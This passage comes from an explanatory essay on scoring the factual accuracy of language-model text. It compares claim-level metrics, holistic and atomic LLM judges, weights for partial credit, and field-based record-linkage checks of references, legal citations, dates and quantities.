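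The choice of K can also change a response's F1@K score. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models make in a subject area, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, an untrained Llama model made about 28 claims per biography, and about 12 of them were supported. A response with 28 claims, 12 of them supported, has an F1@K of 0.43 if K is 28 and 0.60 if K is 12.

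Amatya and colleagues also had two annotators check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It probably underestimates precision, and its rejection of a claim is weak evidence that the claim is false.

None of the five training methods improved much on the untrained model in these tests, and the differences between them were smaller than the effects of changing the evidence, K or the judge. A three-point gain in factuality from an old model to a new one means little unless both scores come from exactly the same procedure.

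### Judging the answer as a whole

Some evaluators keep a middle label and ask a language model for a single verdict on the whole answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this with splitting. The judge saw a question, an answer key and an answer, and had to label the answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". Zhang tried four sets of instructions:

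- **Split the answer:** list the answer's claims and check each against the key.
- **Holistic:** judge the whole answer on correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- **Split the key:** list the key's claims and check whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both:** do both kinds of check.

The answers came from three datasets, with 200 questions and 400 answers in each. Half the answers were exact copies of the key. In TruthfulQA, the other half were wrong answers, typically common misconceptions. In ASQA, which has ambiguous questions, and QAMPARI, which has questions with long lists of answers, the other half gave only the first half of the correct answers. Zhang labelled these "partially supported". GPT-4.1 had the following accuracy:

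| Instructions | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Holistic | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
| Split the key | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes, so their number indicates cost. On ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite ranked the four sets of instructions in the same order.

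Splitting the answer into claims worked badly on ASQA because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. The judge then finds no errors and has no list of what is missing. GPT-4.1 marked only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as partial when told to split the answer, compared with 87% when told to split the answer key. In a smaller test with two Claude models, explicitly asking for completeness didn't close the gap.

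The result depends on what "partially supported" means. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that contained no errors. One gave the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but not the date Congress passed it. Under the new labels, splitting the answer came first for all three judges and splitting the key came last. The margins were small, with GPT-4.1 scoring 54, 53 and 51 correct out of 60, and only one person did the labelling.

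"Partly correct" can therefore mean that an answer leaves something out or that it gets something wrong. Zhang's partial answers all left something out, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for a statement like the one about NVIDIA, which is complete but has a wrong year.

Holistic scores can also be unreliable when the criterion is vague. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 26 answers from 1 to 10. The two models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 on how well the answers were grounded in their sources, but 0.81 on a more concrete criterion, how well the answers connected findings from at least two papers. This supports part of the case for atomic claims, since a narrow question seems easier to answer consistently.

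### Whether the cited source supports the claim

A citation-support metric measures only whether the cited source supports the claim, so a true claim fails if its citation leads to an irrelevant passage.

Cochran used one to compare two systems that answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One searched the papers for relevant passages. The other browsed a wiki that Claude Opus 4.7 had written from the papers. Claude split the answers into 466 claims, and GPT-5.4 compared each claim that had a citation with the text it cited:

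| Label | Passage search (132 cited claims) | Wiki (241 cited claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Partial | 31.1% | 51.0% |
| Contradicted | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported | 12.1% | 7.1% |

These percentages exclude uncited claims, which made up 12% of the claims from passage search and 24% of those from the wiki. If uncited claims count as failures, the supported shares fall to 47.3% and 31.6%.

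Two human annotators were much more lenient than GPT-5.4. They checked 100 of the cited claims and agreed with each other on 94. The first judged 78 claims to be supported, and the second 82. GPT-5.4 agreed with the first annotator on only 69 claims and with the second on only 65. In every disagreement, the annotator accepted a claim that GPT-5.4 called partial or, in a few cases, contradicted.

The check also showed that a programming error in the first version of the analysis had cut cited passages to 1,500 characters before they were passed to GPT-5.4. This affected 128 of the 132 claims from passage search and none from the wiki, whose excerpts were shorter. In that version, only 18.9% of the passage-search claims counted as supported, and the wiki seemed far better. On the human labels, neither system had a clear advantage.

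A reference can match in every field and still fail this kind of test, because the fields don't affect whether the source supports the claim. In Cochran's data, one answer attributed a position to a passage that explicitly rejected it. Another gave a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, as 0.057 where the cited text had 0.066.

A citation alone is weak evidence that a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

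How close a number is to the one in the source also doesn't reliably show whether the source supports the claim. GPT-5.4 at first marked one claim as contradicted because its hazard ratio, a comparison of risks, was 1.38 and the source's seemed to be 1.37. The source's table listed both numbers, for two slightly different definitions of a heart problem, and the answer had used both correctly.

### What justifies half credit

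Turning labels such as "partial" into a score requires choosing a number for each label. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) give a supported answer 1, a partially supported one 0.5, an uncertain one 0.25 and an unsupported one 0. In a separate check of individual claims, they give "uncertain" 0.

This scale mixes a degree of truth ("partially supported") with a degree of belief ("uncertain"). Averaging them makes two answers that the judge couldn't assess count the same as one that is half right.

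The value of 0.5 can also decide which system wins. In Cochran's results, suppose a partial label is worth w:

score = share supported + w × share partial

| Value of a partial label | Passage search | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| 1 | 84.9% | 92.5% |

Passage search leads if w is below about 0.62, and the wiki leads if it is above. The labels alone don't determine w, because they rank "supported" above "partial" and "partial" above "unsupported" without establishing that the two steps are the same size.

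One way to choose w is to measure how often people accept claims that the judge labels partial. The figures from Cochran's human check imply that GPT-5.4 labelled 47 of the 100 claims as supported. Of the other 53, one annotator accepted 31 (58%) and the other accepted 35 (66%). The acceptance rate for partial claims alone was probably higher, because neither annotator accepted any claim that GPT-5.4 labelled unsupported. For this judge, w should probably be above 0.5, and it may be high enough to put the wiki ahead. A stricter or more lenient judge would need a different value.

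This makes w the probability that a person would accept the claim, which works when the judge is too strict but not when everyone agrees the claim is partly wrong. For those claims, w could be the share of the claim's parts that are right, as in TriQua. Claims with qualifiers in the biographies averaged 1.3 qualifiers, so a claim with one wrong part would typically keep a half or two-thirds of the credit. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable approximation for short claims, but not for long ones.

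An editor may care more about the work each error causes. If a partly supported claim takes a fifth as long to fix as an unsupported one, it should lose a fifth of the credit, so its weight w is 0.8. But w should be close to 0 for a wrong drug dose in an otherwise accurate sentence. An evaluator can report the share of each label so that readers can apply their own value of w, or can at least check whether the ranking changes as w goes from 0 to 1.

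## Field-by-field scoring of other structured claims

References suit field-by-field scoring because they have named fields and a database to compare them with. A few other kinds of factual claim have both as well:

| Claim | Fields | Comparator | Database in place of the bibliography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | Case name, volume, reporter, page, court, year | Name similarity for the parties, stricter tests for the numbers | CourtListener or Westlaw |
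| Date | Event, day, month, year | Distance in days | Wikidata or an official register |
| Quantity with a unit | What someone measured, number, unit | Relative error after converting units | Statistical tables or the cited source |
| Subject-relation-value statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France" | Subject, relation, value | Name similarity for subject and value, exact match for the relation | Wikidata |

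CourtListener is a free archive of US court opinions, Westlaw is a subscription service for lawyers, and Wikidata is a free database of general facts.

### Legal citations

Courts, like conferences, now receive made-up citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified over 1,000 court filings that contained them. They also had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents from 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for the newer GPT-5.1.

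A US case citation looks like this: Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It gives the parties, the volume (997), the reporter (F.2d, a printed series of decisions), the page where the case begins (762), the page that supports the point (767), the court (10th Cir.) and the year (1993).

The volume, reporter and first page in a case citation identify the case much as a DOI identifies a paper. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that searches for them among CourtListener's 18.1 million citations. As with a DOI, a successful lookup doesn't show that the citation names the right work. In Liu and colleagues' example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", the volume, reporter and page belong to a different case, Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. An ambiguous reporter abbreviation can also match several cases. For example, "1 H. 150" matches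 one in Handy's Ohio Reports and another in the Hawaii Reports.

A verifier therefore has to compare the case names too, and lawyers abbreviate these heavily. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a checker that marked some real cases invalid because the brief abbreviated their names, for example with "U.S. Dep't of Justice". Expanding standard abbreviations before the comparison would prevent this. A string comparator can then handle typing errors. One brief from before language models misspells "Plyler v. Doe" as "Plyer v. Doe", and the two surnames have a Jaro-Winkler similarity of 0.96.

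Volume and page numbers need different comparators. Another of these older briefs cites 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, a one-digit error that points to the wrong volume. If the name, court and year all agree, a typing error is the most likely explanation, so a near match on volume should earn partial credit. A page number should be scored by whether it falls within the case. A checking agent that looked up page 608 of a volume found nothing because the case it was looking for begins on page 599.

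Citations to statutes are harder to check because they have fewer fields. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) studies citations to Ukrainian law, which consist of a code and an article number. The Civil Code runs to article 1308, so almost any wrong number below that matches a real article, and the citation includes no name to check the number against. An invented number is obvious only if it is too high, such as article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at 193.

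Ovcharov also measured how much the database affects the apparent hallucination rate. Four models each answered 100 legal questions, and a program checked the articles they cited against a database of citations from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be hallucinated. With a much larger version ten weeks later, the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. Ovcharov checked 54 of a fifth system's citations that were missing from the early version, and all of them named real articles.

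US databases have gaps too. About 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues collected from real briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used numbering specific to Westlaw or a rival. Of the 132 correct citations of this kind in their test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

### A real case that doesn't say what the brief claims

In one Pennsylvania lawsuit, a brief cited Blackwell v. Eskin, 916 A.2d 1123, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The citation leads to a real case, but the opinion does not contain that rule. Every field matches, so the match probability would be close to 1, even though the brief would mislead a judge who relied on it.

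Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts with five types of error. The table shows what a checker needs in order to find each type, and the share of those errors that two systems found. The systems were GPT-5 in the researchers' own framework and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Both could search CourtListener and the web.

| Error | What the checker needs | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
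|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | List of citations | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and numbers belong to different cases | List of citations | 100% | 83.8% |
| The supporting page is wrong | Opinion with page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is inexact | Text of the opinion | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | Text and legal judgement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* makes the same distinction. A database lookup can find the first two errors in the table, but finding the other three requires the opinion itself. But about a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

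Field comparison could still help with quotations, because a string comparator can find the closest passage in the opinion and show which words differ. It can't show whether the opinion supports a legal claim. In one example, the researchers changed "These rules" to "Any private policies" and added "under Kansas law" to a sentence about claims for wrongful dismissal. Most of the words are the same, but the sentence states a different rule.

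GPT-5's higher detection rates came with many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code.

### Dates and quantities

Comparing dates by the number of days between them is better than comparing day, month and year separately. For example, 31 December 1968 and 1 January 1969 differ in all three but are only one day apart.

Some common mistakes produce large distances, though. Barack Obama was born on 4 August 1961, and swapping the day and month gives 8 April, which is 118 days away. A verifier can give swapped dates their own agreement level, since a swap is much more likely to be a slip than a coincidence.

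For quantities, the usual comparator is relative error:

relative error = |stated value − true value| ÷ |true value|

Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high. A text that gives 8,800 metres has a relative error of 0.6%, which most readers would accept as rounding. A text that gives 8,849 feet has an error of 70% after conversion to metres. The right number with the wrong unit should also have its own scoring level, because it is a serious mistake but strong evidence that the writer had this fact in mind.

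Relative error makes sense only on scales where zero means "none". If the true temperature is 1 °C and a text gives 2 °C, the error is 100%. In kelvins, the temperatures are 274.15 and 275.15, and the error is 0.4%. Miller's objection applies here too, because the score depends on the language used to describe the facts. For temperatures, the difference in degrees works better.

The verifier must also establish that both numbers measure the same thing before it can interpret a small error. The two hazard ratios that GPT-5.4 mixed up, for example, measured different things. The description of what was measured is therefore the most important field of a quantity, and it is usually free text.

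### Statements with a subject, a relation and a value

Wikidata stores facts as triplets, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To check a statement against it, a verifier must find the right subject, and names are often ambiguous. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, looked up the people, places and works in a set of factual questions and found several possible Wikidata entries in about 30% of cases. They took the entry with the lowest ID number and later removed examples where the description didn't fit the question. A verifier could instead choose the entry using match weights from record linkage, for example by comparing occupations and birth years as well as names.

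Missing values are a bigger problem. One question asks for August von Hayek's child, and the most specific accepted answer is the economist Friedrich Hayek. But Friedrich had two younger brothers, so a model that named one of them would get no credit for a correct answer. A person has only one birthplace, so a different value in the database contradicts the claim. But relations such as "child of" or "author of" can have many values, so a different value may only mean that the database is incomplete.

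### Half a point for a near match

Researchers in information extraction have given partial credit to fields since the early 1990s. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), programs read news reports and filled in templates with slots such as the date, place and victims of an attack. Chinchor, in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, gives these formulas for comparing a program's answers with a human answer key:

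recall = (correct + 0.5 × partial) ÷ possible

precision = (correct + 0.5 × partial) ÷ actual

"Possible" is the number of values the program should have given, and "actual" is the number it gave. In a sample report, the date slot had 90 correct and 10 partially correct values, with 114 possible and 110 actual. With half credit for each partially correct value, recall was 95 ÷ 114, or 83%, and precision was 95 ÷ 110, or 86%.

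Two years later, Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, replaced these with an error rate as the official measure:

error = (incorrect + 0.5 × partial + missing + spurious) ÷ (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

A spurious value is one the program gives for a slot that should be empty. For example, a program with 10 correct, 10 partial, 25 incorrect and 10 spurious values has an error of 40 ÷ 55, or 73%.

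The half point can change a score considerably. In the same MUC-3 report, the location slot had 88 correct and 24 partially correct values out of 118 possible. Its recall is 75% if a partial match counts for nothing, 85% if it counts for half a point and 95% if it counts for a full point. Chinchor listed partial credit among the matters needing closer study. According to *MUC-7 Test Scores*, the organisers had dropped partial credit by the seventh conference.

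Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, describe a contest in which programs had to find drug names in medical texts. They scored each program in four ways, from a strict test that required the exact words and the right type of drug to a partial test that accepted overlapping words of any type. The best program had an F1 of 0.715 on the strict test and 0.856 on the partial one.

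nervaluate, an open-source program that implements these tests, uses the MUC formulas for the partial one. It counts "of warfarin" as a partial match for "warfarin". If a program finds three drug names exactly and two partially, misses one and invents one, its precision and recall are both (3 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 6, or 67%.

A partial match here means that the program marked slightly too much or too little text, not that it got a fact slightly wrong. neleval's *Approximate matching* describes a finer rule that gives credit by the share of overlapping characters. "Warfarin" makes up 8 of the 11 characters in "of warfarin", so a simple version of this rule would give a precision of 0.73 instead of 0.5.

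### Credit for true but less precise answers

Yona and colleagues give partial credit for a different reason. Their method, GRANOLA, accepts answers at several levels of detail, such as "December 1, 1958", "December 1958" and "1958" for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. It also gets a score for informativeness:

informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1))

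Here i is the level, starting at 1 for the most detailed, and λ sets how fast the score falls. If λ is 0.69, the full date scores 1, the month 0.5 and the year 0.25. An answer that matches no level scores 0.

GRANOLA and the MUC rules could rank the same two answers differently. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for Bils's birth date, one answer was "March 22, 1958". A MUC scorer might give this half a point for the right year. GRANOLA should give it zero, because Bils was not born on that day, but it gives 0.25 to the less detailed answer "1958". Like Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, GRANOLA never ranks a false answer above a true one.

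In practice this depends on how the program recognises a match. GRANOLA counts an answer as a match if its word-level F1 score passes a threshold. The false date "March 22, 1958" contains the only word of the accepted answer "1958", so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. With a threshold below 0.5, it would count as correct.

Yona and colleagues tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models on 12,452 questions. When the models answered normally, accepting less detailed answers raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because the models nearly always gave a detailed answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had the model state only what the answers had in common. For Bils, 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 would become "1958". With this method, accepting less detailed answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

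The detailed answers therefore understated the models' knowledge. But Yona and colleagues point out that vague answers are also easier to guess. A model could guess that someone was born in Russia from a Russian-sounding name, with no other information about the person.

### A fixed half point or an estimated weight

The half point in the MUC rules and the λ in GRANOLA are both choices, whereas a match weight comes from counts.

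In the MUC-3 report, 24 of the 113 locations that the program gave were partially correct, or 21%. Suppose that a partial match means the right country but the wrong town, and that 40% of reports about *different* attacks also match this way, because most attacks in the news happened in a few countries. The weight for a partial match is then log2(0.21 ÷ 0.40), or −0.93. In this example, a partial match earns half a point even though it is slight evidence that the two reports describe different attacks.

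The weights can also reduce the credit for answers that are easy to guess. Suppose birth dates are spread evenly over 100 years. Ignoring errors, an unrelated person has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the birth year, so agreement on the year has a weight of log2(100), or 6.6. Agreement on the month and year has a weight of 10.2, and agreement on the full date 15.2. The year alone is worth 44% as much as the full date, compared with 25% under λ = 0.69. If half the people with Russian-sounding names were born in Russia, the answer "Russia" for someone with such a name has a weight of only log2(2), or 1.

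These weights measure evidence and don't account for how useful an answer is. The answer "1958" is enough for a reader who only needs to know whether Bils is over 60, but a clerk filling in a passport form can't use it. Someone still has to decide how much a near match is worth for each purpose, so a fixed credit can be reasonable.

### One sentence scored both ways

Only the year is wrong in the sentence "Fellegi and Sunter published 'A Theory for Record Linkage' in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 1968." The paper appeared in 1969.

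A claim-level metric might split it into four atomic claims:

- Fellegi wrote "A Theory for Record Linkage".
- Sunter wrote "A Theory for Record Linkage".
- The paper appeared in the Journal of the American Statistical Association.
- The paper appeared in 1968.

Three of the four are supported, so the precision is 3/4. If the program also extracts "The Journal of the American Statistical Association is a journal" and "'A Theory for Record Linkage' is about record linkage", the precision rises to 5/6, although the sentence hasn't changed.

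Field comparison uses the agreement levels and illustrative figures that gave Reference A its score:

| Field | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Exact | +9.81 |
| First author | Agrees | +6.57 |
| Venue | Agrees | +3.81 |
| Year | One year apart | −0.22 |
| Total | | +19.97 |

With even starting odds, the match probability is 0.999999. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against a match, it would still be 0.999. The verifier would report this probability with a list of fields showing that the year is 1968 in the sentence and 1969 in the record.

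The share of correct fields is also 3/4, so both methods give the sentence the same score. Field comparison also measures the size of the error. If the year in the sentence were 1868, precision would still be 3/4, but the field report would show an error of 101 years.

Now suppose the sentence began "The Nobel laureates Fellegi and Sunter", though neither won a Nobel Prize. A claim-level metric would extract two more false claims, and precision would fall to 3/6. The field comparison wouldn't change, because a reference has no field for prizes. Because it checks only the fields of a reference, field comparison ignores padding and also misses this falsehood.

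### Comparing the approaches

| | Claim-level metric | Fields with fixed partial credit | Match weights with a field report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Share of claims that the evidence supports | Share of fields that are right, with a chosen value for near matches | Probability that claim and record describe the same thing, with each error listed |
| Labelled data | Needed to test the judge | An answer key for each test | Needed to check calibration, and useful for estimating weights |
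| Resistance to padding | Low without a relevance filter | High | High |
| Coverage of free text | Most factual claims | Only claims with fields | Only claims with fields and a database |
| Cost | Several model calls and searches per text | Low once someone has written the key | One lookup and some arithmetic per claim, after extraction |

The match probability has the clearest meaning, but only if it is calibrated. The share of supported claims needs no calibration, although it depends on how a program splits the text into claims.

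Claim-level metrics can resist padding by counting only claims that are relevant to the question, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. Such a filter would lower the score of the sentence about Fellegi and Sunter from 5/6 back to 3/4. But a language model has to judge relevance, and the filter that Amatya and colleagues tested often removed relevant claims too. Under the MUC rules, padding lowers the score because any value that isn't in the answer key counts as spurious.

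Checking citations with GPT-5 takes far more work than looking them up. Free Law Project's service looks up 60 citations a minute, so a brief with 1,000 citations takes about 17 minutes. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each of the short texts from Liu and colleagues, which average about 3.5 citations. At that rate, the same brief would need over 4,000 steps, though GPT-5 also checked quotations and legal support, which the lookup can't check.

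### Claims that have no fields

The main objection to extending record linkage beyond references is that most claims in ordinary prose have no fixed fields, and no database lists all the true ones. "Fellegi and Sunter made record linkage respectable among statisticians" has a subject, but there is no database of who made which methods respectable to check it against. Forcing such a claim into fields can also leave out the part that most needs checking. A verifier could reduce "Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 paper ended the use of clerks in record linkage" to an author, a year and a topic, find that all three match, and miss that the claim is false.

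I think this objection is right about most prose, but it only rules out using field comparison to check every kind of claim. A verifier can split a text into claims, use a claim-level metric for most of them, and use field comparison for references, case citations, dates and quantities. These are worth separating because their errors are easy to state and correct, and a person can confirm each error against a single record.

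The methods can also fill gaps left by the others. When a database has no record of a claim, the verifier can search more widely before flagging it. GPT-5 did this for the 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener and confirmed 40 of them from other sources. When the fields do match, a claim-level check can then test whether the cited case or paper supports the sentence.

The verifier should report the results separately, because a match probability of 0.9999 and a precision of 0.75 have no meaningful average. For a legal brief, it might report that 38 of 40 citations lead to the named case, one has a wrong volume number, and one matches nothing. It might then report that the opinions support 31 of the 38 claims that cite them.
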